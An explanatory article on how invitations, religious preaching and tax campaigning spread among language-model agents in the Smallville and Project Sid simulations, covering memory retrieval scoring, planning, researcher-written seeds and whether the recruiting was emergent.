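# How invitations and recruitment spread in simulated societies of language-model agents: Smallville, Project Sid and their successors

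## The two simulated worlds and how an agent in them hears, remembers and acts

A language-model agent is a simulated character whose speech, plans and actions come from a large language model and a store of memories. The language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. It keeps no record of its earlier output on its own, so the agent's designers save what happens to the character as sentences and give some of them to the model each time it produces the character's next remark or action. Since 2023, several teams have put groups of such agents into sandboxes, closed simulated worlds in which researchers set the starting conditions and can record everything the agents do. A run is one complete simulation.

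Agents in these worlds recruit each other by passing on party invitations, asking for help with decorations, preaching a religion and campaigning over taxes. Recruitment here means that one agent's words lead another agent to know, do or profess something that serves the speaker's goal. Most of the evidence comes from two sandboxes, Smallville and Project Sid, whose builders had different aims and gave their agents rather different architectures.

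### Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, a cartoon town in the style of the video game The Sims. Twenty-five agents live there, and the town has a cafe, a bar, a park, a school, a dormitory, shops and houses. The team, four from Stanford University and two from Google, wanted characters whose behaviour human observers would find believable. They hoped to use such characters to improve games, rehearse difficult conversations, try out prototypes of social platforms and test theories in social science.

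Joon Sung Park, the lead author, cared most about the social science, according to *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Park compared the work with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which the residents were dots on a grid, and hoped that agents with biographies would restore some of the complexity that Schelling had to leave out. "We didn't design anything at a societal level," Park told the institute. The code has rules for how a single agent perceives, remembers and plans, but none for how an invitation spreads, so any news that travels through the town has to travel by way of those individual processes.

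The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, because access to the stronger GPT-4 was still by invitation. The main run covered two days of game time. Park and colleagues report a pace of roughly one real second per game minute, at which two game days would take 48 minutes, but they also report that simulating all 25 agents took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. The full simulation was presumably slower because the software handled the agents one after another.

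Park and colleagues caution that they use phrases about agents going to places or taking actions for convenience, and that these phrases do not imply humanlike agency. The same goes for "hears", "remembers" and "decides" below. In each case, software assembles a text, the model continues it, and the software turns the continuation into a movement, a remark or a new memory.

### One invitation, step by step

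Isabella Rodriguez runs Hobbs Cafe. Before the simulation begins, the researchers give her the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. Suppose a customer walks in on the 13th.

At every time step the sandbox server sends each agent a description of all the other agents and objects within a preset visual range. The descriptions are plain sentences, such as one recording that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over a coffee. They go into the agent's memory stream, a list in which each entry has a text, a time of creation and a time of last access. An agent must therefore be physically near another before it can pass on an invitation. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts the town to study disease and social behaviour, and its planning prompts (the text the software gives the model) explicitly rule out phones and the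 internet, so news moves only when two agents meet.

The software next uses the model to determine whether Isabella should react to the customer and, if so, how. The prompt contains a short description of her character, the time, her current activity, what she has just observed and a summary of relevant memories. The software gathers these memories by searching for her relationship with the customer and for what the customer is doing. After most observations, the agent simply carries on with its plan.

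Choi and colleagues, who worked with the original code, report that the choice to start a conversation came down to a single true-or-false answer from the model, and that small changes in the wording of the prompt could flip it. They replaced the answer with a score from 0 to 10, which their software converts into a probability, so that a score of 7 gives a 70 per cent chance of a conversation. In their version the model makes this judgement only when an encounter meets certain conditions, for instance that the two agents are close together and have not interacted recently. The number of conversations in a town, and so the number of chances to pass on news, therefore depends partly on how a prompt is worded.

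If Isabella speaks, the model writes her opening remark from her summarised memories of the customer and the reaction it has just selected. The software then treats the remark as an event in the customer's surroundings and retrieves the customer's memories of Isabella and of anything related to her words. The model determines whether the customer replies, and the exchange continues like this until one side ends it. Isabella's goal does not guarantee that she mentions the party, because the goal must be in the text given to the model when it writes her lines, either in her character description or in the retrieved memories.

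That text can be crowded. For *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Smallville agents at the technology company Tencent to make them cheaper to run. They found that each conversation in the original design pulls in 30 to 45 memories, which take up about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). Many are trivial or repetitive, and Yu and colleagues argue that so much text makes it harder for the model to pick out what matters. In their runs of the original design, the student Klaus Mueller sometimes mistook Isabella, the cafe owner, for a fellow student.

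After the conversation, the dialogue stays in the customer's memory stream. The customer is now an aware agent, meaning one that has received the invitation and holds it in memory. The software never deletes the entry, but it can fail to retrieve it later.

### Which memories come back

The memory stream soon grows longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Park and colleagues therefore score every memory against the current situation and give the model only the highest-scoring ones. The score has three components.

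Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so its raw value after h hours is 0.995 to the power h. Importance is a whole number from 1 (purely mundane) to 10 (on the scale of a break-up), which the model assigns once, when the memory enters the stream. In Park and colleagues' examples, cleaning up a room gets a 2 and asking one's crush out on a date gets an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation. A language model turns both texts into embedding vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the software computes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions.

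The software then rescales each component so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the three with equal weight:

score = recency + importance + relevance

An invented example shows how the memory of an invitation is scored. On the evening of the 13th, a customer remembers hearing about the party ten hours ago, which the model rated 6 for importance, and cleaning up a room one hour ago, which it rated 2. Across all the customer's memories, the time since last access runs from 0 to 40 hours, importance from 1 to 9, and cosine similarity to the current situation from 0.2 to 0.8. After ten hours of decay, the invitation has a raw recency of 0.951. The least recently accessed memory has 0.818, so the invitation's recency rescales to (0.951 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818), or about 0.73. Its importance rescales to (6 − 1) / (9 − 1), or about 0.63.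 Relevance depends on the current situation, so the table covers two cases. A memory that fits the situation has a raw cosine of 0.74, which rescales to 0.90, and one that does not fit has 0.26, which rescales to 0.10.

| Situation | Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend asks about plans for Valentine's Day | Invitation | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 2.26 |
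| A friend asks about plans for Valentine's Day | Cleaning the room | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| The customer is thinking about housework | Invitation | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| The customer is thinking about housework | Cleaning the room | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 2.00 |

The memory of the invitation ranks well above a recent, trivial memory when the conversation is about Valentine's Day, but below it otherwise. One higher-ranked memory doesn't keep the invitation out of the prompt, which has room for dozens, but an agent that has spent the day among objects and passers-by has many recent, trivial memories, and together they can crowd it out.

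With a decay factor of 0.995, a memory left alone for two days still keeps 79 per cent of its raw recency value. But the formula then rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, however narrow their range, so in a two-day run a memory's age can count for as much as its importance. In the example, one point of importance is worth roughly five hours of ageing. The clock also restarts each time a memory is retrieved. An invitation that comes up in one conversation is therefore more likely to come up in the next, even if nobody is enthusiastic about the party, while one that nobody mentions becomes less likely to be retrieved.

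### From memory to plan

Some memories are conclusions that the model has drawn from other memories, which Park and colleagues call reflections. When the importance ratings of an agent's recent observations add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and has it propose three broad questions about them. The software then retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model writes a handful of insights with references to the memories that support them. These insights are added to the memory stream and ranked for retrieval like any other memory.

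Reflection affects recruitment mainly by changing whom an agent chooses as a companion. In an example from Park and colleagues, the model has to name someone Klaus would like to spend an hour with. It picks the dormitory neighbour he passes most often when given only raw observations, but picks Maria, who shares his interest in research, when it also has his reflections.

An invitation to an event tomorrow also has to get into tomorrow's plan. To start the day, the software gives the model the agent's character description and a summary of the previous day, and the model writes an agenda of five to eight items. It breaks these down into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes, working out the details only for the near future. An invitation from the 13th therefore reaches the morning plan for the 14th only if the character description or the summary mentions it. When an agent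 reacts to something, the model also rewrites the rest of that day's plan, so an agent who sees Isabella hanging decorations could in principle add the event even if the morning plan left it out.

Choi and colleagues wrote their own prompts for this step. The model combines an agent's current status, its thoughts and its notes on upcoming plans into a new status for the next day. It must give the exact date, time and place of anything scheduled, and must not assume that a planned conversation has already happened. These rules seem meant to prevent failures such as an agent knowing about a party but not when it starts, or a host's records listing guests as invited when she had only planned to invite them.

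Once an agent's plan includes the party, the model still has to choose where the agent goes. It picks from a list of places the agent knows, and the prompt tells it to stay in the present area if the activity can happen there. Park and colleagues list the points at which this process can fail: the host may forget to invite people, the guests may forget the invitation, and those who remember may not decide to come. They then report that the party did take place.

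### Project Sid

Project Sid came from a company, Altera, with a different ambition. Altera's *What is Project Sid?* gives the company's mission as building "digital humans" and argues that this requires building societies of them, because so much of what is human lies in relationships. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* reports that Altera's founder, Robert Yang, closed a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2023 to concentrate on the company.

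In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) asked whether large groups of agents can make what they call civilisational progress by taking up specialised roles, keeping and changing common rules, and handing on culture. They did not study recruitment directly, but their experiment on rules included agents who campaigned over a tax, and their experiment on culture included priests who sought converts.

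The agents live in Minecraft, a video game with an open landscape in which players gather materials, make tools and chat. Ahn and colleagues chose it because agents can act and talk freely in it and it can hold many of them at once. The base model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The title page gives a range of "10 – 1000+" agents, but the social experiments they analysed had fewer than 1,000. The tax experiment had 29 agents and lasted 20 minutes of real time. A study of how agents divide up roles had 30 and lasted just as long, and one on long-term relationships had 50 and ran for more than four hours, or twelve days in the game. The study of culture and religion used a single run of 500 agents over two and a half hours. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the Minecraft server and left agents unresponsive at times, so Ahn and colleagues drew no social findings from them.

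An agent in Project Sid does several things at once, whereas Smallville's software takes an agent through perceiving, retrieving memories and acting in sequence. Project Sid's design is called PIANO, for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration (Ahn and colleagues sometimes write "Input" for "Information"). It has ten modules, including ones for memory, generating goals, talking, carrying out skills such as mining, and comparing an action's expected outcome with what happened. All the modules read from and write to a shared record, the Agent State, and each runs at its own speed. Small neural networks produce quick reflexes, while slower deliberation about goals can run in the background without delaying a reply to a neighbour.

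Under this arrangement, an agent can say one thing and do another. Ahn and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents, Abby and Bob. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. One call to the language model produces her cheerful yes. A separate call, which does not include the promise, chooses her action and sends her off to explore. Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he was never given. A single call could produce both the words and the action, but Ahn and colleagues argue that this becomes unworkable once an agent has to coordinate many outputs, such as speech, gaze and the movement of separate limbs.

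Their remedy is a module called the Cognitive Controller, which alone makes the high-level decisions. A bottleneck passes it only the relevant information from the Agent State, and the controller then sends its decision to the other modules. The decision strongly influences the modules that produce speech, which should keep Abby from promising a pickaxe when she has decided to go exploring. But Altera also wants its agents to chat about ideas unrelated to what they are doing, so whether an agent's yes is a commitment or small talk depends on the context.

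Ahn and colleagues remark that they can also use the bottleneck to make agents highly sociable, by ensuring that social information always reaches the controller. So how readily an agent responds to an appeal depends partly on a design choice, which another team could have made differently.

The social information comes from a social-awareness module, which interprets how other agents behave and feel. Agents keep running summaries of one another. In the experiment on roles, the software put these summaries into a prompt every five to ten seconds, together with the agent's traits, the village's goal and the agent's current aim. The model then either kept that aim or wrote a new one. One agent's actions can therefore change what another works on within minutes, without waiting for an overnight plan. Ahn and colleagues also ran ablations, removing components to see what the modules contribute.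 Their simplest agent kept only memory, skill execution and the controller.

A message is harder to trace through a Project Sid agent than through a Smallville agent, because Ahn and colleagues describe the memory module in only a line or two, as a store of conversations, actions and observations over several timescales, and publish no counterpart to Smallville's retrieval score. The agents lack vision and have little spatial reasoning. In the analysis of the 500-agent run, each speaker is surrounded by an area within which others can hear the words, so agents have to be nearby to hear a message, as in Smallville.

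The pickaxe problem can also arise in agents that don't do everything at once. A Smallville guest accepts an invitation in dialogue, but the plan for the next day comes from another call to the model, made many game hours later with a different selection of memories in the prompt. Abby's words and actions also come from separate calls, though hers run at the same time. In both cases, the agent's "yes" is a sentence the model generated to fit that point in the conversation, and the action needs a separate cause.

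### The stages of recruitment

This is the main reason to split recruitment into steps before asking how well agents do it. Recruitment starts from a seed, which is a goal, trait or piece of information that researchers write into an agent before a run, such as Isabella's party. For the news to spread, agents must then meet, one must decide to talk, and the speaker's prompt must happen to contain the news. In a relay, an agent other than the seeded one passes the invitation on, so the news can reach agents whom the host never meets.

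Uptake means doing what the invitation asks, such as coming to the party, rather than just knowing about it. It depends on the agent's plan and on whether the agent retrieves its memory of the invitation at the right moment. In enlistment, the other agent also takes on part of the work towards the recruiter's goal, usually dropping something it was about to do. Conversion changes what an agent professes or supports, and researchers have to choose an outward sign of it. Project Sid measures religious conversion by whether certain keywords appear in an agent's speech, so the talking module can produce a convert whatever the rest of the agent is doing.

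An agent can reach one of these stages without having gone through the one before. One agent can spend a morning telling friends about a party that it never adds to its own plan. Another can help hang the decorations and then go to the library instead of the party. A count taken at one stage is therefore a poor guide to the next, and any claim that agents "recruited" others should specify which stage was measured.

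## What the researchers wrote in before any agent recruited another

Researchers vary a great deal in how much of the recruiting they write into an agent beforehand. They can tell the agent outright to recruit, as when they make it a preacher who must win converts. They can give it a goal that recruiting would serve, such as holding a party, and leave the model to come up with the idea of inviting people. If they do neither, any recruiting the agent does is spontaneous. When an agent told to preach does so, it shows that the model can follow an instruction, but it would be much more surprising if an agent started a movement unasked.

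The seed also continues to influence agents after the run starts. Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph about each Smallville resident's occupation and relationships, and the software split it at the semicolons into separate starting memories. At regular intervals, the software searches an agent's memories for its core characteristics, its current occupation and its feelings about its recent progress. The model summarises the results, and the summary goes into many later prompts. The prompt can therefore mention Isabella's party whenever the model picks her reaction to a customer, writes her next line or plans her day. The summary changes as the agent gains new memories, so the starting paragraph may not always dominate it.

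In *Project Sid*, the seed includes a list of sentences, called traits, addressed to the agent. The published prompts for choosing a goal, commenting on the laws and voting all have a slot for these traits, so here too the model's input repeatedly includes text from the seed.

### Agents told to recruit

The religion in Project Sid was Pastafarianism, the parody faith of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Ahn and colleagues placed 20 of its priests among the 500 agents and published the seed of one of them, Norman. All four of his traits are about winning people over. He is a passionate believer who seeks converts, he "cannot help but continue to invite others", he is good at recasting other people's interests so that they will want to join, and he is determined to reach as many people as possible. The seed thus gave him his aim, persistence and technique, and left the model to choose his words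 and find people to talk to.

Nona, the example of an ordinary agent from the same run, is laid-back, procrastinates and avoids work. She and Norman both start with a few minerals and memories of where the six villages are, so the main difference between them is that the researchers told Norman to preach.

The tax campaigners had similar instructions. Each run had three campaigners, either all for higher taxes or all against. Thorin, a warrior and community leader, considers the existing rate of 20 per cent "incredibly high" and wants it at 5 to 10 per cent. His traits include instructions to "approach other agents, explain the benefits of lower taxes" and ask for their support, in detailed conversation if possible. Lira, a miner who favours higher taxes, wants a rate of at least 25 per cent. The traits of the sample voter, a builder called Axel, cover putting up buildings and getting materials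 from other villagers, but not taxation.

In the anti-tax run that Ahn and colleagues present in detail, the amended constitution set the tax rate at 5 to 10 per cent, the same range the researchers had written into Thorin's seed before the campaign began.

### Agents given a goal that recruiting would serve

Smallville has nobody like Norman, at least as Park and colleagues describe it. They report that they gave Isabella the intent to hold her party, and that she then invited friends and customers as she met them. They quote the whole starting paragraph of another resident, the pharmacist John Lin, but only paraphrase what they gave Isabella, so the paper doesn't show whether her description also told her to invite people. This could be checked in the starting files in the code, which Park and colleagues put on GitHub in July 2023. If those files have her inviting guests from the outset,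 she belongs in the same group as the priests.

Later descriptions of her don't settle this. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in a tutorial called *Hands-on LLM-based Agents*, print a profile in which she is friendly, outgoing and hospitable and loves to make people feel welcome, but the part about her current activities dates from the day of the party, when the inviting was over. Choi and colleagues publish her status for the morning of 14 February in one of their runs, and there she "continues to invite her customers and friends in person". The model had written that status overnight, so the inviting could come from her starting description or from something she took up on the 13th. Either way, her prompts from then on contained something close to an instruction to recruit, written by the model.

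From the paper's account, it is reasonable to conclude provisionally that Isabella recruited people to serve her goal. But that goal was also close to an instruction to invite people. A party needs guests, so a model continuing the story of a hospitable cafe owner who is planning one will very likely have her invite people.

Park and colleagues left somewhat more to the model in Sam Moore's case. They added his candidacy for mayor to his memories, and he told Tom Moreno about it at the grocery store. A candidate needs people to know he is running, but he can go about it in many ways. In the exchange that Park and colleagues quote, Sam announces his candidacy and gives his reasons without asking for Tom's vote.

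In Smallville, a user can also give an agent an idea during a simulation by speaking as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the message as a directive. When a user told John Lin that he was going to run against Sam in an election, John decided to run and shared the news with his wife and son, though the message had not mentioned telling anyone.

Park and colleagues gave Maria Lopez a crush on Klaus Mueller, not a plan to invite him to the Valentine's party, but the crush gave her an obvious reason to ask him, and she did. The chain of invitations they describe most fully therefore drew on two details they had written in, Isabella's party and Maria's crush.

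| Agent | What the researchers wrote in | Kind of recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| Norman, priest (Project Sid) | Seeks converts, keeps inviting others, recasts their interests to win them over | Instructed |
| Thorin, tax campaigner (Project Sid) | Wants a rate of 5–10%, approaches others for their support | Instructed |
| Isabella, cafe owner (Smallville) | Intends to hold a party on 14 February, 5–7 p.m. | Goal-serving, going by the paper's paraphrase |
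| Sam, candidate (Smallville) | Is running for mayor | Goal-serving |
| Maria, student (Smallville) | Has a crush on Klaus | Goal-serving |
| Nona, ordinary villager (Project Sid) | Is laid-back and avoids work | Any recruiting would be spontaneous |
| Axel, voter (Project Sid) | Builds, and gets materials from others | Any campaigning over tax would be spontaneous |

### Did anyone recruit without a seed for it?

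At least one invitation in Smallville seems to have arisen without a researcher asking for it. In an interview after the run, Klaus mentioned that Wolfgang Schulz, whom he had recently met, had invited him to lunch with another friend. Park and colleagues do not report seeding any agent with anything about lunch. The only reported evidence for the invitation is Klaus's own statement. The team checked agents' claims about the party, the election and each other against their memories, but describes no such check for the lunch.

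Other residents tried to turn Isabella's party to their own purposes, pressing ideas on her such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. The researchers had not written the party into these residents' descriptions, but what they had written may still explain the suggestions. One resident, Ayesha Khan, is described as writing a thesis on the language of Shakespeare's plays.

Choi and colleagues report another possible case. In one of their simulations the agents read an article about complications of type 2 diabetes, and Isabella then planned to use the party to raise awareness of the disease. The article was about hospital admissions and contained no call to spread the word. But the published prompt for a parallel condition, with an article about swine flu, asks how the news might affect the character's behaviour, social interactions and activities, and the diabetes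 prompt was presumably the same apart from the article. A model answering that question for a sociable cafe owner with a party the next day could easily arrive at Isabella's plan.

Project Sid ought to be the better place to look for ideas that the researchers did not write in, because 480 of its agents were not priests. Ahn and colleagues describe the cultural themes that circulated among the agents as "spontaneously generated". Agents in the town of Woodhaven talked a lot about ecology, for instance, and those in Clearwater about pranks. To find the themes, the researchers had a language model summarise the agents' goals, took keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation" from the summaries, and searched each agent's goals for them.

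This doesn't separate spontaneous themes from seeded ones. A language model had generated the ordinary agents' traits to cover a wide range of social types, and of those 480 seeds only Nona's has been published. If some of the others were written as dancers or keen gardeners, their talk of dance parties and tree planting came from their seeds, much as Norman's preaching did. The first two of the 13 themes the researchers list, the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings, presumably go back to the priests. A theme can also appear in an agent's goals without the agent having tried to interest anyone else in it.

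### Whether the recruiting was emergent

Park and colleagues call the social behaviour in Smallville "emergent rather than pre-programmed". Their argument is roughly that nobody scripted what any agent would say and that the researchers supplied only one intent, Isabella's, so the invitations, the date and the gathering at the cafe must have arisen from the agents themselves.

The claim about scripting is correct, and the re-runs support it. Choi and colleagues ran three pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair had the same first day, but the agents in only one of them read about swine flu that night. In the third pair, the Isabella who had read nothing went on inviting people. The Isabella who had read about the epidemic postponed the party and set aside the working day to tell her regular customers, among them Eddy Lin, who came by at about half past two. Both started from the same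 description, so a fixed script would not have produced this difference. But the absence of a script doesn't show that an agent acted without instructions, since Norman's sermons were also unscripted and he had been instructed to give them.

The claim about a single intent is less accurate. In their introduction, Park and colleagues trace the party to "a single user-generated seed suggestion", but later in the paper they count two things that the user set, Isabella's intent and Maria's crush. Neither count includes the 25 starting paragraphs. In John Lin's paragraph, he and Tom Moreno "like to discuss local politics together", and he thinks Sam Moore is a kind man. When John and Tom later discuss Sam's chances in the election, the news is partly spreading by itself, but the researchers had already made both men inclined to talk about it. They had also written in who knew whom. In the relationship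 map that Choi and colleagues publish for their version of the town, Isabella begins with nine acquaintances.

Retellings tend to understate the researchers' role even more. *Stanford Smallville Virtual Town Part 2* (2026), a blog post, sums up the lesson as "Minimal User Intervention, Maximal Social Behavior" and describes Maria as helping with the decorations on her own initiative. In Park and colleagues' account, Isabella asks her to help and she agrees.

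A narrower version of the claim is true. At the start, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam knew about his candidacy, so any other agent who knew about either by the end must have learned about it during the run.

Even if both claims are granted in their strongest form, they don't show that the behaviour came from anything other than the seeds and the underlying model. Park and colleagues themselves suspect that instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a language model follow requests and answer helpfully, made the residents too cooperative. Isabella rarely said no to the ideas people brought her, even when they didn't suit her character, and when the team later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. An agent this agreeable will accept invitations and offer help whatever the town's social life is like.

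Their ablations cannot separate these influences. They removed agents' access to observations, plans or reflections and compared the resulting interview answers, all drawn from the same finished run. They chose not to rerun the simulation under each condition because the runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. The results are good evidence that memory and planning make answers more believable, but they don't show why invitations spread. They also report no run in which they removed Isabella's intent or gave her one that needed no guests.

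Park and colleagues can fairly reply that even if Isabella was bound to invite people, the guests were not bound to do anything. No agent's seed included relaying the news, asking someone to the party as a date or turning up with the others at the right time. Park and colleagues describe these behaviours as "initiated by the agent architecture".

The reply is strongest for the relay. Agents whose descriptions had never mentioned a party heard about one and told others, passing on another agent's goal without the researchers having arranged it. The reply is weaker for the date, given Maria's crush. Coordinated arrival falls in between. Isabella's seed specified the day, hours and place, and the invitation included them, so the guests did not have to negotiate a time. But they had to remember the details and act on them, and fewer than half of those invited did.

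Much of the disagreement about "emergent" goes away once the comparison is clear. Park and colleagues were comparing their town with video games, where a designer who wants a party has to script the behaviour of dozens of characters by hand. Telling one character that she wants to hold a party and getting guests is a real change from that. The word fits in this sense, but it fits badly if a reader takes it to mean that the agents came up with recruiting on their own. Park also seems to have meant something modest by it. In the interview with Stanford HAI, he compared the group's behaviour to a domino effect, saying that if the individual agents are believable, "collectively they should also behave like humans". He was surprised instead that the individual agents worked at all.

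### Propagation and the impulse to recruit

Ahn and colleagues write that their agents lack "robust innate drives", such as survival, curiosity or community, that would set off real social development. They add that because the agents run on models trained on existing human knowledge, they cannot show social inventions such as democracy, money or systems of communication arising from nothing. Their tax experiment reflects this limitation, since the researchers supplied the constitution, the 20 per cent tax, the voting procedure and an agent to manage the election, then watched what the villagers did with them.

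The same limitation applies to religious zeal. Norman's trait list includes an urge to convert people, so if he preaches for two hours without tiring, that trait is the first explanation to consider. The 500-agent run therefore cannot show that language-model agents are inclined to proselytise, but it can show what happens to a doctrine once someone is pushing it. Ahn and colleagues say they introduced the priests for this purpose, because a fixed creed with a known starting point is easier to track than ideas that crop up anywhere. The Smallville party is easier still to trace, because it started with a single agent.

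The tax experiment comes closest to testing the effect of seeding a recruiter, because the researchers ran it four times with campaigners on one side and four times with campaigners on the other. Opinion among the voters moved towards the side the campaigners had been told to take, which is evidence that seeded campaigners can steer other agents. Every run had three campaigners, so the experiment does not show whether Axel and his neighbours would have started a tax revolt without Thorin.

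Evidence of an impulse to recruit would have to come from agents like Axel and Nona, who have no cause to promote, or from Wolfgang inviting people to lunch without a reason that someone had written in. Neither team counted such invitations. The logs of both worlds would presumably contain them, along with the seeds needed to rule out a written-in reason.

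## How far the news of a party travels

News has spread when more agents know about it than before. An agent can hear about Isabella's party from Isabella, in a direct invitation, or from another agent, in a relay. With direct invitations alone, the number of guests can't exceed the number of agents the host talks to. A count of the agents who know about the party at the end of a run doesn't show whether there were any relays, so it matters how researchers made the count and what else they recorded.

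### Counting the agents who knew

After the two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents. They asked each one whether it knew about the Valentine's Day party and whether it knew who was running for mayor, and labelled each answer yes or no. For every yes, they checked that the model had not made the answer up by searching the agent's memory stream for the conversation in which it had learned the news, and they found one every time.

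During the run, the number of agents who knew about the party grew from 1 to 13, or 52 per cent of the town. The number who knew about Sam Moore's candidacy grew from 1 to 8, or 32 per cent. These totals include Isabella and Sam, so 12 agents learned of the party and 7 learned of the candidacy.

Park and colleagues describe this check only for agents who answered yes, but an agent can have the news in memory and still fail to report it. Rajiv Patel, a painter, had heard about Sam's candidacy but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election too closely. Tom Moreno was unsure whether there was a Valentine's party, yet remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The software had retrieved his memory of that plan but not his memory of the party itself. If being aware means holding the news in memory, the counts of 13 and 8 may be slightly too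 low.

The counts of agents who knew the news also don't measure accuracy. Isabella correctly told an interviewer that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. An agent who passed on that detail would still increase the number of agents who knew about the candidacy.

In their version of the town, Choi and colleagues counted who knew about the party by reading the agents' memories directly at 4:55 p.m. on 14 February, five minutes before it was due to start. This method doesn't miss agents that fail to recall what they know. It also leaves out any that heard about the party too late to go, whereas Park and colleagues interviewed their agents after the party had ended.

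*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review of simulations with generative agents, lists Park and colleagues' paper among the 8 out of 29 that validated, in some form, the spread of something through a network. Park and colleagues confirmed that the news had moved through dialogues recorded in the log, but they had no human town to compare it with.

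### Running the town again

The figures of 13 and 8 come from a single run. The earliest re-implementation to report comparable counts is the cheaper version of the agents that Yu and colleagues built in 2024, again with GPT-3.5-Turbo and the 25-person town. Their paper gives 8 and 13 as the results for the original design, but these are the numbers Park and colleagues had published, evidently repeated for comparison and not the result of an exact replication. In Yu and colleagues' own "multiple experiments", whose number they don't state, 4 to 12 agents knew about the candidacy and 12 to 17 knew about the party.

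Choi and colleagues used the newer GPT-4.1-mini. In the three runs in which no agent read about a disease, an average of 12.67 agents knew about the party. In the single run with the article about diabetes, 13 agents did.

So news of the party reached roughly half the town or somewhat more under three versions of the software and two language models. News of the candidacy varied much more, reaching between 4 and 12 agents. Park and colleagues' figure of 8 could easily have been 4 or 12, although some of that range may come from the changes Yu and colleagues made to the agents' memories.

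The three teams' agreement on the party is evidence about only one town, because they all used essentially the same map and cast, with Isabella as the host. Yu and colleagues also describe her as planning to hold the party and "invite as many people as possible", while Park and colleagues describe only an intent to hold one. If Yu and colleagues' wording comes from the starting files, the news spread partly because Isabella was instructed to spread it.

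That might also help explain why news of the party reached more agents than news of the candidacy. Both started in the same run, with the same language model and the same acquaintances, so none of these can account for the gap. But Isabella works at a cafe counter where people come to her, and she needs guests by a fixed date. Sam has no such counter, and nothing in his seed, as Park and colleagues describe it, has a deadline. A run in which Sam held the party and Isabella stood for mayor would help separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the news, but none of the three teams reports one.

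### Who heard it from Isabella

Park and colleagues drew a diagram of the invitation's path through Isabella and 12 other agents. They do not state in the text or the caption how many of the 12 heard from Isabella directly and how many heard from other agents.

Their examples don't settle the question either. Maria relayed the invitation to Klaus, but when the researchers interviewed him, he said Isabella had invited him. Perhaps both had, or perhaps the model named Isabella because she was the host. Either way, an agent's account of who invited it doesn't reliably show how the news reached it.

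A relay also spreads the news only if the listener hadn't already heard it. When John Lin told Tom that Sam was running for mayor, Tom had already heard it from Sam, so the number of agents who knew stayed the same. To identify the relays that informed someone new, a researcher would have to find the conversation in which each agent first heard the news and note who was speaking. The logs make this possible because every memory is timestamped.

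Without that breakdown, the count of 12 could reflect a great deal of relaying or very little. Twelve people is not many for a cafe owner to tell in two days. In Choi and colleagues' version of the town, Isabella starts with nine acquaintances. The agents had about 110 two-agent conversations on the 13th, so the average agent took part in nearly nine. Isabella could plausibly have reached most of the 12 on her own. Park and colleagues' result is good evidence that an invitation can spread from one agent to half a town, but only weak evidence that guests passed it on to each other.

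### Knowing someone and talking to them

The town's acquaintance network, the map of which agents know each other, also grew during the run. Park and colleagues asked every agent whether it knew of each of the other 24, once at the start of the run and once at the end. They counted two agents as acquainted only if each knew of the other. The density of the network is the share of all possible pairs that are acquainted:

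density = 2E / (V × (V − 1))

Here V is the number of agents and E is the number of acquainted pairs. With 25 agents there are 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 possible pairs. The density rose from 0.167 at the start, about 50 pairs, to 0.74 by the end, or 222 pairs. Each pair counts as an acquaintance for both members, so the average agent went from 2 × 50 / 25 = 4 acquaintances to nearly 18.

Park and colleagues checked these answers against the agents' memories too and found that 6 out of 453 were hallucinated. The 453 are presumably the yes answers at the end of the run, because 222 mutual pairs would account for 444 yes answers. If so, nearly all the acquaintances were mutual.

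Twelve agents didn't report knowing about the party, even though three quarters of all pairs in the town knew each other. Any of the twelve with 18 acquaintances must have had at least 7 acquaintances who knew about the party, because only 11 other agents didn't report knowing. Either none of those acquaintances told the agent, or the agent heard and forgot.

One reason is that an agent can know of another without having spoken to them. John Lin's starting paragraph says he knows of his neighbours Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz but hasn't met them. At the end of the run, Tamara was one of the agents who had heard of neither the party nor the candidacy.

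Another reason is that two agents can talk about something else. Sam first met Latoya Williams on a walk in the park, and she mentioned a photography project, which he asked about when they next met. Their meeting added a pair to the acquaintance network, but Sam doesn't mention his campaign in the lines that Park and colleagues quote.

Agents also have only about nine conversations a day, so an agent with 18 acquaintances can speak to at most about half of them in that time. As the network gets denser, the chance that any particular acquaintance hears the news on a given day may well go down.

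Choi and colleagues' disease experiment looks like a test of how much the spread of news depends on conversation. In runs where the agents had read an article about swine flu, the town had an average of 73.67 conversations on the 14th, compared with 142.67 in runs without the article. But the average number of agents who knew about the party fell only from 12.67 to 10.67, so roughly halving the number of conversations seems to have kept the news from about two agents.

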